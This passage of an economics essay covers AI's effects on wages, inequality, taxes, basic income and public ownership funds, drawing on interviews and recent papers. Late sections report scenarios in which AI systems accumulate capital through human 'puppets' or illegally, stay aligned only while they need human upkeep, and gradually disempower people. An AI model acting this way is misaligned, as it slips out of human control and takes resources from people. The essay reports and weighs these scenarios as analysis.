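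The labour share falls because workers lose all the pay for a task when it is automated, however little the employer saves. If AI does a $100 contract review for $45, lawyers lose $100 and the firm or its clients save $55. If AI does it for $95, lawyers still lose $100, but the saving is only $5. AI that is barely cheaper than people is the worst for workers, because it displaces as many of them as far cheaper AI would but creates little new wealth that could raise demand for their work elsewhere.

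Phil Trammell of Epoch AI, one of the economists Patel interviewed, thinks this bad case is possible but unlikely, since technology that could replace so many people would probably also make the economy grow very fast. But Korinek and colleagues get a similar result using values within the ranges they consider. They combine the substantial scenario's capabilities with the extreme scenario's rate of replacement and a slow supply of new capital. In this case, GDP is 7.2 percent higher than without AI, but total pay is lower by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP.

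In all the scenarios, wages depend heavily on how readily investors supply capital, measured by how much more they provide when the return on it rises by 1 percent. If computers and data centres are slow to build, their owners can charge more for them, and that money comes out of wages.

| Extra capital when its return rises by 1 percent | Average wage, substantial | Average wage, extreme |
|---|---|---|
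| 1% | −1.6% | −9.2% |
| 3% (main assumption) | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| 6% | +3.7% | +18.3% |
| As much as firms want at the old return | +5.6% | +30.1% |

Whether the average worker gains or loses in the extreme scenario depends on the paper's main assumption, a figure that is already generous. The paper says that five years of saving at historical rates would provide less, but predicts that the world's investors will pay for computing power that takes only a year or two to build. This year's spending on data centres supports that prediction, but shortages of chips and memory suggest that supply is still slow.

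Employers can respond to cheap AI by cutting pay or by cutting jobs. If pay adjusted immediately in the extreme scenario, cognitive wages would be 42 percent lower than without AI, and only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If pay adjusted very slowly, wages would be 2.8 percent higher than without AI, but 24 percent of these workers would be unemployed. The figures in the main table, which assume that half of the gap closes each year, lie in between.

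The model leaves out robots, so the authors stop at 2030, and someone choosing a career now can't take the 34 percent gain for builders and cooks as a forecast. In the model, a displaced accountant who becomes an electrician earns an electrician's full wage from the first day, although real workers who change occupation usually earn less at first. The model also omits the job losses that follow when unemployed people spend less. But growth could be higher than in the table, because faster research doesn't lead to better AI in the model. The authors attach no probabilities to the scenarios, but they asked nearly 11,000 American adults what they expected of AI, and the typical answers led to results close to those of the substantial scenario.

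### When better machines make the young poorer

All these models assume that people will keep investing as their wages fall. Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues drop that assumption in *Robots Are Us*, and in their model better technology can eventually make the whole country poorer. Output and wages rise at first but later fall, and output can settle permanently below its starting point.

In *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, Kotlikoff models an economy in which people work and save part of their wages when they are young, then spend everything when they are old and leave nothing to their children. The economy produces goods from machines and computer code. Young people can either write code or do work that doesn't need it, such as being a priest. Then a new technology makes code last longer.

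At first this raises programmers' wages. Priests retrain as programmers, and the young save more, which pays for more machines. But the old code doesn't wear out, so after some years new programmers are competing with everything earlier programmers wrote, and wages fall.

Suppose each generation saves half its wages, and those savings pay for all the machines that the next generation uses. If wages rise from 100 to 110, savings rise from 50 to 55, and the economy gets more machines. If wages later fall to 75, savings fall to 37.5. The economy then has better code but a quarter fewer machines than at the start, and it may produce less in total.

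The result depends on the assumption that only young workers save. If the owners of code reinvest their profits or leave wealth to their children, the money for machines doesn't disappear when wages fall. Kotlikoff defends the assumption by arguing that there is hardly any evidence that most people in rich countries care about the next generation in this way. That may be true of the typical household, but large companies are paying for the data centres out of profits and borrowed money, and very rich shareholders can't spend most of what they own.

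Korinek and Suh make an equally strong assumption in the opposite direction. Their economy consists of one household that lives forever and saves more when returns rise. To reach 18 percent growth, it has to reinvest 56 percent of its output. In their simulations, machines produce half their own value each year, and a tenth of them wear out. If the household reinvested only 20 percent of its output, it would have almost nothing left for new machines after replacing the worn-out ones, so growth would fade away.

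Real saving probably lies between these extremes, which makes a permanent decline less likely than *Robots Are Us* implies. Some countries are still more likely than others to end up poorer and with fewer machines. Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda find in *Robots* that more productive robots are more likely to harm young workers and later generations where people save little and where buyers readily accept automated goods in place of human-made ones. Benzell and colleagues add that careful redistribution can prevent the decline, but blunt measures, such as weakening intellectual property rights, can make it worse.

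### Work that people want from people

The most hopeful reply is that people care who does certain work for them. Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, calls such work the relational sector. He told Patel that ballet dancers are a misleading example because the sector could be much wider. Doctors, for instance, spend much of the day on paperwork. If AI did the paperwork and patients would still pay extra to hear a diagnosis from a person who could comfort them, being a doctor would remain a human job.

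Imas and his colleagues tested the preference by asking people to bid real money for an art print. When only one copy existed, people offered much more if they believed a person, rather than an AI, had made it. When there were 500 copies, the human print lost much of its value, while the AI print was worth the same as before. Buyers apparently wanted a connection with the artist, and mass production weakened it. The experiment covered only art, and Imas admits that nobody has collected similar data for most jobs.

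Restrepo doubts that people would still prefer human service if AI were much better. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from the best medical system in the world because it lacked a human touch. He is probably right about diagnosis, but the parents might also want a nurse to sit with the child.

Even a modest preference for work done by people could support wages if the economy became rich enough. Workers today receive about 60 of every 100 units of income. Suppose output rose tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, and machines made everything except what people specifically wanted from other people. Workers as a group would earn as much as they do now if 6 percent of all spending went to those services. At 10 percent they would earn two thirds more, and at 2 percent they would earn a third of today's pay. In Hanson's model, wages rise with output again if human-only work keeps a small,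 constant weight in the economy, though the economy then takes 27 months to double instead of 18. Korinek and Suh get a similar result from what they call "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges.

Trammell expects the share to be very small. He imagines an economist in medieval Mongolia trying to predict how people would spend their money if they were much richer. People can use only so many horses and eat only so much yogurt, so the economist might have concluded that nearly all the money would go to singers. Instead, people invented thousands of other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share. AI could also keep the share small by producing goods that don't exist yet, such as drugs for a longer and healthier life.

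But even if there are a huge number of machines, people may not spend most of their money on them. The number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold, yet computing's share of the economy has been falling because each transistor became so cheap. Trammell accepts that the same could happen to AI's products, in which case most spending would go to human services. We can't tell whether this would happen because too little is known about what very rich people would want, so a worker would be unwise to count on it.

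### The American labour market in late 2026

So far there is little sign of a collapse in jobs. Imas told Patel that a larger share of Americans of prime working age had jobs in 2026 than at any time except around 2000. Korinek and colleagues say AI has had a muted effect on the labour market and that the evidence is mixed on whether starting pay has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI.

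High employment can hide a loss of income. Between 1920 and 1940, American telephone companies gradually replaced their operators with automatic exchanges. According to Imas, most of the operators found other work, but at lower pay. He thinks such a slow change could be worse for workers than a sudden one, because a jump of two or three percentage points in unemployment would force the government to act, while a gradual loss of pay might not.

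Economists disagree about whether workers' share of American income has fallen in recent decades. Imas cites research suggesting that the decline disappears if one applies the same accounting rules to every year.

Current figures can't show which of the three scenarios is under way, because the scenarios hardly differ before the end of 2027. After that, the substantial scenario would be easy to recognise. The labour share would be four percentage points lower by 2030 than in 2026, almost as large a fall as the usual figures show for the four decades after 1980. Office workers' pay would also be falling behind that of builders and cooks.

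## Who would own the growth, and could it be shared?

If wages become a small part of national income, what people can buy will depend mainly on what they own and what governments give them. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns, inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless governments redistribute heavily. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Patel, argues that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right once machines can do all the work. Without redistribution, the people who were richest at the transition, or their heirs, would eventually own nearly everything.

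### Capital that no longer needs workers

Suppose machines worth 100 earn their owners 8 percent a year. If the owners double the number of machines but can't find more workers, many machines stand idle, and the return might fall to 3 percent. The owners now earn 6 instead of 8, while workers earn more because they have become scarcer relative to machines. Trammell thinks this effect has kept capital accumulation from increasing inequality in the past. He cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that machines do not easily replace labour in the American economy as a whole.

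If machines could run, repair and build one another, doubling their number might lower the return on them only from 8 percent to 7 percent, so their owners' income would rise by 75 percent. If the owners kept adding machines, capital's share of income would approach 100 percent. Trammell adds that wages might still be very high in absolute terms.

This step could fail if people spent a large enough share of their money on Imas's relational sector, the work that people want from other people. Trammell replied in the interview with Patel that it matters who does the spending. He said some people will soon have all the machine-made goods they want, while others will want ever more computers to explore the universe. In his view, the second group has more reason to save, so it will end up with most of the wealth and put it into machines. Patel pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg hires martial arts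 instructors and dancers but leaves most of his fortune in Meta shares.

Imas answered that rich people will invest less and consume more if the return on capital falls. That is reasonable, but the return may not fall much if machines keep producing new things people want. The shift toward consumption would also have to be very large to preserve the present distribution of income. If a fifth of all spending went to human services, capital would still receive about 80 percent of income, twice its share today.

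### Who owns capital today

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. If a quarter of the population shared everything equally and the rest had nothing, the coefficient would be 0.75. The table uses Trammell's figures for the United States.

| | Gini coefficient | As unequal as if everything belonged, in equal parts, to |
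|---|---|---|
| Income before redistribution | 0.42 | 58 percent of people |
| Wealth | 0.75 | 25 percent of people |
| Publicly traded shares | Over 0.9 | Fewer than 10 percent of people |

The richest 1 percent of American households own 54 percent of the publicly traded shares that households hold, and the poorer half own 1 percent. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The wealth coefficient is somewhat uncertain because Trammell first used 0.83, from a UBS report that is no longer online.

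If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, income would become as unequal as wealth is now. But poorer people hold more of their wealth in assets that would gain less from automation. Houses make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and an ordinary house doesn't help build robots or run computers. Company shares and stakes in start-ups would gain most, so Trammell suggests that the Gini coefficient for income could settle at around 0.95, even if everyone saved the same share of their income and earned the same return. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

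This part of the argument is hard to dispute because it relies on who owns what today. One commenter on the essay objected that AI systems will probably come to own most capital themselves, in which case today's rich would also lose their position as the main owners.

### Would the gap keep growing?

People save different shares of their income. Suppose machines return 20 percent a year, nobody earns wages, and a man and a woman start with equal fortunes. If she reinvests 90 percent of her return and he reinvests half of his, her fortune grows 18 percent a year and his grows 10 percent. After 30 years, hers is about eight times as large as his.

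How soon such savers would own most of the economy depends on how much everyone else saves. If people like her start with 1 percent of all wealth and everyone else behaves like him, they own half of it after about 65 years. If everyone else reinvests 80 percent, it takes about 270 years. That leaves time for heirs to squander fortunes and for new entrepreneurs to overtake old families, as they have in the past. Trammell expects both to happen less often, because family trusts can stop heirs from spending their fortunes and because the entrepreneurs of an automated economy would be machines that already have owners. Still, the spiral is a slower and less certain danger than the initial jump in inequality.

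Rich people also have access to better investments. Private companies held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and 19 percent when Trammell wrote. Much of a young technology company's value lies in ideas that outsiders can't easily judge, and only large investors can afford to investigate them. Anthropic's stock market listing in November reduces this advantage a little, since anyone can now buy shares in a leading AI laboratory. But the company was already worth more than a trillion dollars by then, and private investors had made most of the gain from its rise in value. Trammell accepts that AI might help small investors judge such companies or pool their savings.

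Poor countries could lose their best route to becoming rich. For about 75 years they have grown faster than rich countries on average, because they had many workers with poor equipment, and imported machines and methods made those workers much more productive. If machines don't need workers, this advantage disappears, and countries' incomes per person stay roughly in proportion to the capital they start with. Oil and minerals wouldn't close the gap, because natural resources earn only about 5 percent of the world's income. Even if the poorest countries owned all of them, their share would probably stay close to 5 percent for a long time.

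This prediction depends entirely on machines needing no workers. It is also about relative incomes. A country with a twentieth of American income could become ten times richer and still have a twentieth if American income also rose tenfold.

### Could the winners pay the losers?

Inequality alone doesn't decide whether the transition makes economic sense, because poorer people might still be better off than before. Under economists' compensation test, a change passes if the people who gain could fully compensate those who lose and still be better off. In the bookkeeping example at the start, investors and customers gained $130 million while bookkeepers, households and the region as a whole lost $125 million. The project passes the test, but the bookkeepers are still poorer unless somebody pays them. A change makes economic sense for everyone only if the winners actually compensate the losers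 and remain better off themselves.

In a rich enough economy, owners of capital could easily compensate workers for lost pay and still come out ahead. For example, if today's output is 100, workers receive 60 and owners receive 40. If output rose to 400 and 90 percent of it went to capital, workers' pay would fall to 40. A 20 percent tax on capital income would then raise 72, which is more than all of today's pay, and owners would keep 288, about seven times what they receive now.

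The calculation leaves out the tax's effect on growth. In the economy where machines return 20 percent and owners reinvest 90 percent of their income, capital grows by 18 percent a year. A 20 percent tax cuts the owners' return to 16 percent, so if the recipients spend all the money, capital grows by only 14.4 percent a year. Over 20 years it grows 15-fold instead of 27-fold. Trammell warns that taxing capital would do more damage in an automated economy than it does today, because growth would depend on saving. People who own nothing would still be better off with the tax, because they would receive a fifth of the smaller income instead of nothing.

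Sharing the growth may be harder in the early years. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models two groups of workers, one whose income grows faster than output and one whose income falls. As AI improves, the smallest tax that leaves nobody worse off rises at first, while the tax needed to keep the split between the groups fixed keeps rising. Invented figures for workers and owners show how preventing losses and keeping a fixed split diverge.

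| Output | Workers' pay | Capital income | Tax on capital income that keeps workers' total at 60 | Tax that keeps workers' share at 60 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 0% | 0% |
| 105 | 57 | 48 | 6% | 13% |
| 120 | 45 | 75 | 20% | 36% |
| 200 | 30 | 170 | 18% | 53% |
| 400 | 40 | 360 | 6% | 56% |

In this example, compensating workers for their losses is most expensive when AI has eliminated much of their pay but hasn't yet made the economy much richer. Even then it is affordable. In the bad case that Korinek and colleagues constructed, where output rises but total pay falls, a tax of about 9 percent on capital income would cover the loss.

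But a single round of automation can fail the test. In the contract-review example, AI did a lawyer's $100 job for $45 or $95. The winners can fully compensate her only if she earns at least that same $45 or $95 in the time she gets back. When displaced workers can't find other work, AI that is only slightly cheaper than they are leaves too little money to compensate them, unless its sellers make large profits that a government could tax.

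Compensating only the people who lose work to AI is difficult too, because the government would have to identify them. Patel asked whether voters would let it send $200,000 a year to a laid-off Meta engineer when many people with jobs earn much less. Paying everyone avoids both problems but costs far more. If 10 people in a town of 100 adults each lose $40,000 a year, replacing their income costs $400,000. Split among all 100 adults, the same money gives each of them $4,000.

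A universal payment therefore needs an economy that has already grown a great deal. Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, calculates that AI profits could finance payments worth 11 percent of GDP, without additional taxes or new jobs, once AI is about five to six times as productive as existing automation. A government that took a larger share of the profits could start the payments sooner.

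### Which taxes would keep working?

Governments get much of their revenue from taxes on wages, so they will need another source if wages shrink. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares the main proposals in a model where production needs both physical capital, including chips and robots, and thinking, which people or AI software can supply.

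While AI is only a tool, human thinking stays scarce, and inequality rises at first but eventually returns to about its old level. If AI takes over some essential tasks completely, inequality rises by more and for longer, then falls again as the remaining human work becomes valuable. Once AI can do every essential task, inequality stays high. Anyone can copy software onto every available chip, so thinking becomes plentiful, and the supply of chips and robots limits production. Almost all income then goes to their owners.

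The policies in the table divide the money equally among everyone. Universal basic income is a regular cash payment without conditions, and universal basic capital gives everyone shares and lets them keep the dividends.

| Policy | Long-run effect on income inequality | Changes who owns the machines? |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Lower | Yes |
| Tax on capital, including chips and robots | Lower | No |
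| Permits to build chips and robots | Lower | No |
| Tax on land or energy | Somewhat lower | No |
| Tax on consumption | Somewhat lower | No |
| Tax on AI tokens | None | No |

These long-run verdicts are the same for partial and full automation, but they matter much more when people can no longer earn a living from work. The survey also calls basic income by itself neutral for inequality, because an equal payment leaves the gap between any two incomes unchanged. That conclusion depends on how inequality is defined. If people with incomes of 10 and 90 each receive 20, the gap stays at 80, but the richer person now has less than four times as much as the poorer one, down from nine times. The survey rightly stresses that someone has to fund the payments.

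*Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on each use of an AI model, collected at the point of sale. At first, this tax might reduce inequality even more than a capital tax, because so few people own the leading AI companies. But in the survey's model, the share of income that goes to AI software falls towards zero, and the tax revenue falls with it.

This criticism of the tax Irwin and colleagues have in mind may be too harsh. Part of a token's price pays for hardware, so a tax on Anthropic's sales, for example, is partly a tax on chips. The tax would still miss a robot factory that ran its own software and sold no tokens.

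Land can't move abroad, and taxing it doesn't reduce the amount of land. But land and other natural resources earn little. In the economy with an output of 400, their 5 percent share is 20, so taking all of it would replace only a third of today's pay. A tax above what the land earns would make owners give it away. City land earns more than these figures include, because people pay to be near one another, but that reason doesn't apply to robot factories.

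A consumption tax doesn't discourage saving as long as its rate stays the same. Someone with $100 pays the same proportion in tax whether they spend it today or invest it and spend $200 in ten years. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) give such taxes a leading role while labour's share of income is falling but people still consume most of what the economy produces. However, the tax reaches the rich only when they spend, and they can leave their money invested for generations. If future governments might not keep the rate constant, the rich can also delay spending until it falls.

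Korinek and Lockwood also find that taxing rent does not reduce efficiency, while taxing normal returns discourages investment. In the bookkeeping example, a government could take the investors' $20 million of rent without stopping the project. But tax officials would have to know how much of the return is rent, and the company has an incentive to understate it.

Some proposals would raise money before the machines are built. Growiec and colleagues describe a plan by the AI Futures Project in which governments would cap the number of robots and chips, auction permits to build them, and pay the proceeds to citizens. Builders would find it harder to avoid a permit they need in advance than a tax on later profits. An annual wealth tax would also apply to capital, including fortunes that produce no taxable income.

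*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) argues for a tax on automation. Suppose a firm saves $20 by replacing a worker, who then spends $50 less in total, split evenly across ten firms, including her old employer. Her employer loses $5 in sales and so gains $15 overall, but the ten firms together lose $30 after counting the $20 saved. In the paper's model, neither basic income nor a capital income tax corrects this, while retraining and giving workers company shares help only partly. An automation tax makes the firm pay for the other firms' losses.

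Imas and Trammell doubt that spending would collapse in this way. The money workers lose goes to owners, who spend or invest it, and it is hard to imagine investors refusing to build data centres during an AI boom. An automation tax may help in a slump, but it would also slow the growth that pays for compensation.

### Cash, shares or a public fund?

Once a government has the money, it can hand out cash or ownership. In *Economic Policy for AGI*, a DeepMind Institute essay, Jacobs and Imas (2026) judge eleven policies by whether they give people control over their lives and a say in politics, protect their welfare, work in different economic scenarios, and are feasible.

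Imas's comments to Patel show that these aims conflict. A negative income tax guarantees a minimum income and reduces the payment as people earn more. If the minimum is $15,000 and the payment falls by 40 cents per dollar earned, someone who earns $10,000 gets another $11,000, and the payments stop at earnings of $37,500. The tax insures people from the day the law takes effect, but a new government can abolish it, and by then people may have no work to fall back on. Imas has the same worry about basic income.

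Shares belong to the person who holds them, so they give more independence, but they wouldn't help much in a crisis six months away. Someone also has to choose the right ones. Anthropic could fail, and an unknown robot maker could take most of the profits. Buying a little of everything reduces that risk, but many of the most valuable companies may be private or not yet founded.

A related DeepMind paper with the same title, *Economic Policy for AGI*, uses multiple AI agents to compare 24 policies on work, welfare and tax. It recommends a phased strategy built around a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy. That makes sense as a first step because it doesn't require knowing which scenario is coming. But it leaves open how to fund the payments. If a government funded them from taxes on wages, it would run short of revenue just as more people needed the payments.

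Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank the proposals by how much control over capital they give citizens. With basic income, citizens influence companies only through the laws their representatives pass. A sovereign wealth fund, which invests on behalf of a country, lets the state vote as a shareholder and collect dividends even if a company moves abroad. Basic capital gives those rights to each citizen directly.

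People could use a basic income to buy shares themselves, which would leave them free to choose. Trammell and Ho give several reasons why the state might still buy shares for them. Some people would save too little, a large fund can enter private deals that a small investor can't, and widespread ownership protects everyone from a few very powerful owners. Growiec and colleagues argue that people shouldn't be allowed to sell or accumulate their basic capital, because otherwise it would soon be as concentrated as other wealth.

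OpenAI has proposed a public fund that would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay its returns to every citizen. According to The Decoder, the company did not say who would finance it, although it also suggested higher taxes on capital gains for the rich and on lasting profits from AI.

A small stake in one AI company would pay each person little. A tenth of Anthropic was worth about $175 billion after its first trading day, or roughly $515 for each American. If the company's value rose tenfold and it paid out 4 percent of that value each year, each person would receive about $206 a year. To replace wages, a fund would have to own a large part of the economy.

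A fund that buys shares in AI companies at the full market price gets a bargain only if those companies do better than investors already expect. Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal to make large companies hand over part of their stock instead. This would give citizens the shares without a purchase, but it would take value from existing owners, as a tax would.

### Capital that can leave

Capital moves abroad more easily than people do. Trammell imagines an investor with equal amounts in two countries, one of which raises its tax. She keeps her old machines where they are and puts all her profits into the low-tax country. At a return of 5 percent a year, it takes a little over eight years for that country to have twice as much of her capital as the other. At 100 percent, it takes about seven months.

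Chips also wear out or become obsolete quickly. If they lose 30 percent of their value a year, which is one estimate for graphics processors, a country that gets no new ones would lose about half the value of its stock in two years. Factories that don't need skilled workers could be built almost anywhere, including at sea and eventually in space.

Governments can defend themselves against tax havens if they act together. In 2010 the United States got Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy by threatening a 30 percent tax on payments to banks that hid American customers. Today's tax havens are small, so the rest of the world can put pressure on them at little economic cost. But a haven full of self-building factories might soon have a larger economy than the countries trying to punish it. RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a report on 26 crisis games with former officials, executives and researchers,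 recommends that governments coordinate their taxes on AI.

A large country has some power on its own. Growiec and colleagues mention a plan that bases companies' contributions to a public fund on their sales in the country, wherever they keep their machines. A company that moved its data centre abroad would still have to pay unless it gave up its customers in that country.

Foreign ownership makes sharing harder for countries that buy their AI from abroad. Suppose a country produces 400, of which 360 goes to capital, and foreigners own three quarters of that capital. Before tax, residents receive only 130. A 20 percent tax on all capital income earned in the country raises 72, but the same tax on only residents' capital income raises 18. The country therefore has to tax foreign owners without driving them away. Growiec and colleagues point out that foreign ownership can even make incomes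 inside the country more equal, because its rich also miss out on the gains.

Such a country could also buy foreign shares, which would pay dividends wherever the machines were located. Norway could afford to do this on a large scale, but a country that depends on cheap labour for its income has little to invest and would need to start investing before wages fell.

### Would people without needed work keep a say?

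Workers can strike, and governments have needed them to pay taxes and serve in armies. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a possible future in which AI and robots end this dependence. The people who control the machines would then have no selfish reason to support basic income, public schools or even elections. Carvalho presents this as an extreme risk and doesn't predict it.

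Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, is much more optimistic. Most Americans don't have a job, because they are children, retired, caring for someone or out of work for other reasons. Countries already know how to support them, and more productive machines make that support easier to pay for. Trammell and Ho likewise note that nearly every rich country makes large payments to old and disabled people whose labour isn't considered valuable. Taxing capital may also meet less political resistance than taxing work, since governments wouldn't need to reward effort that machines had made unnecessary.

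These examples show that a society can support people who don't work, but they don't fully answer Carvalho. Workers help pay for pensions through their taxes, and they vote for pensions partly because they expect to grow old. The owner of a robot factory can't expect to lose his capital in the way that workers expect to age. No country has tested whether its welfare state would survive if almost nobody's work was needed.

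Trammell suggests that people might keep some power even if they were no longer useful, because they could still do damage, for example with engineered diseases. The commenter who expects AI systems to own most capital made the strong objection that diseases threaten people much more than they threaten a state run by machines, and that a government that feared its citizens for this reason would want to have fewer of them or watch them more closely.

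People's power would be more secure if they could physically control the machines. Trammell and Ho consider giving each citizen a piece of equipment with an off switch, so that people could stop production as striking workers do. They acknowledge that this sounds cartoonish and that building such switches into power stations would be dangerous. Ordinary voting shares are less dramatic, but they work only while courts and companies respect them.

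Shares still offer more protection than a monthly payment. A government can cut a basic income without touching anyone's property, but cancelling small shareholdings would weaken rights that the largest shareholders also rely on. Workers may find it easiest to get such shares while employers still need their labor. *Achieving Abel* (Brothers Judd Blog, 2026) quotes the political scientist Andy Hall, who doubts that offers from AI companies can replace pressure from workers, because the powerful have usually shared their gains only when the people affected forced them to.

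## Could output grow while humans gain little from it?

A basic income or a share in every company is worth only what people can buy with it. An economy could keep growing while nearly all its resources went into machines that make more machines. Statisticians calculate GDP by adding up consumption and investment and adjusting for foreign trade, so a new mining robot adds to GDP just as a new sofa does.

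Suppose an economy consumes 70 units of output and invests 30 this year. Consumption then stays at 70 while investment grows by 20 percent a year. After 20 years, investment is 1,150 and GDP is 1,220, so measured growth has averaged 13 percent a year even though people consume no more than they did at the start.

Humans may not have lost anything. If they own the machines, they can switch them to building houses or making medicines later, which is why people normally invest. They lose if the machines wear out first or belong to somebody else, and GDP doesn't show whether either is true. A country that scraps 30 robots a year and builds 30 new ones counts all 30 new ones in its GDP, although it has no more robots than before.

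Growth figures also depend on which year's prices are used. Trammell described to Patel a world in which one robot can turn into 100 within a year while the number of ballerinas stays the same. Suppose an economy makes one robot and one ballet performance, each worth $100, and a year later makes 100 robots worth $1 each and still one performance worth $100. Output has risen about 50-fold at the old prices but only about twofold at the new ones. American statisticians would average the two results to get tenfold growth. A ballet lover with no use for robots would be no better off.

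GDP can even include work that is useless to the buyer. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) warns of a "Hollow Economy", in which AI produces far more than people can check. If a city pays $1 million for AI inspections of 10,000 bridges and its engineers can check only 500 of the reports, the full $1 million counts as output even if many of the unchecked reports are wrong. Buyers usually notice bad work eventually, so this is most worrying where mistakes take years to show. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) proposes treating GDP and profit as partial signals and judging an economy by people's lasting ability to live well, but offers no formula for measuring that. A simpler precaution is to watch human consumption per person as closely as GDP.

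### Companies without people

Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *Ascended Economy?* takes the idea to its extreme. In it, a battery company replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with machines. An investment fund run by software then buys the company, which switches from making batteries for family cars to making them for trucks that carry raw materials. If machines also run every bank, supplier and customer, the economy can build mines, railways and even spaceships without serving any humans.

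Two companies would be enough to form such a loop. One makes mining robots from steel, and the other uses the robots to make steel. If each robot yields enough steel for two more before it wears out, the number of robots doubles every generation, even with no outside customers.

Alexander doubted that companies would form large closed loops that serve no human. The first companies had to sell to people, and later ones sold to those companies, so every chain of customers should end with something a person wants. Every chain of shareholders should also end with a person. A closed loop would therefore have to form by accident. He gave the example of two pricing programs that reacted to each other until a book about fly genetics cost more than $20 million. That accident changed only a price, whereas a loop of real companies would use up steel and land, and any human shareholders would notice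 that they never received a dividend.

Gradual drift is easier to believe. Alexander imagines a hundred layers of companies between a mine and the nearest human customer, each supplying something slightly different from what the next one needs. If each layer passed on 99 percent of its customer's wishes, only 37 percent of the human customer's wishes would reach the mine.

### Why firms and states serve people

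*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy without any accident or plot. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American GDP. A café serves its customers because they have money, and most of them earn it from employers who need their work. If employers no longer need that work, the café has less reason to serve those customers.

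Several pressures favor using AI instead of people, which could leave humans with little of the gain from growing output. A company that has people approve every decision may lose business to one that lets AI decide in seconds. Employers must pay social contributions and follow safety rules for their staff, but not for software. People may also stop learning skills they expect AI to replace. A $100,000 degree that raises pay by $10,000 a year is a good investment over a 30-year career, but not for a student who expects the job to disappear in eight years. Employers would then have fewer trained people to hire and even more reason to use AI.

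States could also come to need people less, as Carvalho warns. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil. Either can pay off the elite and the army, and has less need to listen to everyone else. They add that redistribution can make the problem worse, because a government that pays everyone's income gains power over the people who are supposed to control it.

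AI systems could similarly come to depend less on people. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models AI systems that have a reason to stay aligned with people as long as they need human upkeep. Suppose people can make 1,000 repairs a day. With 1,000 machines, each can get one repair a day, but with 100,000 machines, each gets one every hundred days. Human help then matters less to each machine, even if the machines have become no better at repairing themselves. This result depends on whether the number of machines can keep growing while human help is so scarce.

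The argument about firms and states describes pressures without measuring them, which is its main weakness. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose their influence. That assumption is questionable, because laid-off workers can vote for limits on data centres long before governments stop needing their citizens. Oil states show that the political part of the mechanism is real, but even they need people to staff their ministries and armies.

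### An economy with two kinds of owner

In the scenarios so far, people could still legally own everything. Growiec and colleagues describe how a second economy could grow alongside the human one. AI systems would first manage AI companies' income, perhaps because companies that allowed this earned more. Later they might gain legal rights, work through human "puppets" who signed for them, or operate illegally. As long as the AI systems respected human property, people and machines would both accumulate capital.

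Profits kept by a machine add no more to people's incomes than profits sent abroad. In the earlier example of a country that produced 400, residents received only 130 because foreigners owned three quarters of the capital. They would receive the same 130 if software owned that share. Statisticians already publish gross national income, which leaves out what foreign owners earn. They have no equivalent for software, although Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital.

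Foreign owners eventually spend money on food, holidays and other things that people sell, whereas a machine might spend everything on more machines. If it did, a tax on human consumption would miss most of the economy, so governments would have to tax capital directly.

Suppose people own 99 percent of all capital and software owns the other 1 percent, nobody earns wages, and all capital returns 18 percent a year. The software reinvests all its returns, so its capital grows by 18 percent a year. People spend an amount equal to 13 percent of their capital each year and reinvest the rest, so their capital grows by 5 percent a year.

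| Year | Human-owned capital | Machine-owned capital | Human share of capital | Human consumption per year | Consumption as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 99% | 13 | 72% |
| 20 | 263 | 27 | 91% | 34 | 65% |
| 39 | 664 | 636 | 51% | 86 | 37% |
| 60 | 1,849 | 20,555 | 8% | 240 | 6% |

After about 39 years, machines own as much as people do, yet people are nearly seven times as rich as they were at the start. The economy's growth rate rises from 5 percent a year to about 17 percent by year 60, which meets the earlier definition of explosive growth. Human consumption grows by 5 percent a year throughout.

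The machines took very little from people in this example. If people had also owned the machines' initial 1 percent and spent at the same rate, they would have 1,868 after 60 years instead of 1,849. People's share fell so far because they spent most of their returns. If they had spent less, so that their capital grew by 10 percent a year, the machines' capital would have taken about 65 years to match theirs.

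Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people keep their wealth but lose their influence over what the economy does. They still consider it an enormous loss, because people could no longer direct most resources to their own purposes. Someone who cares mainly about living standards might gladly accept it. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even their basic needs in a rich economy.

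### How land and energy could turn a smaller share into a loss

A falling share becomes dangerous when people and machines both need something in fixed supply, such as land. Suppose people and machines in the example each spend a tenth of their income on renting land, so they get land in proportion to their income. People rent 99 percent of it at the start, 51 percent after 39 years and 8 percent after 60. By then their income has risen nearly 19-fold, but the rent on a field has risen 224-fold, so they have to grow their food on a twelfth of the land they once used.

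But the rent goes to whoever owns the land. If people still owned it, they would receive 370 a year from the machines by year 60, more than the 240 that people consume in the table. They could also keep the fields they needed instead of renting them out. People who had no land or had already sold it would be worse off.

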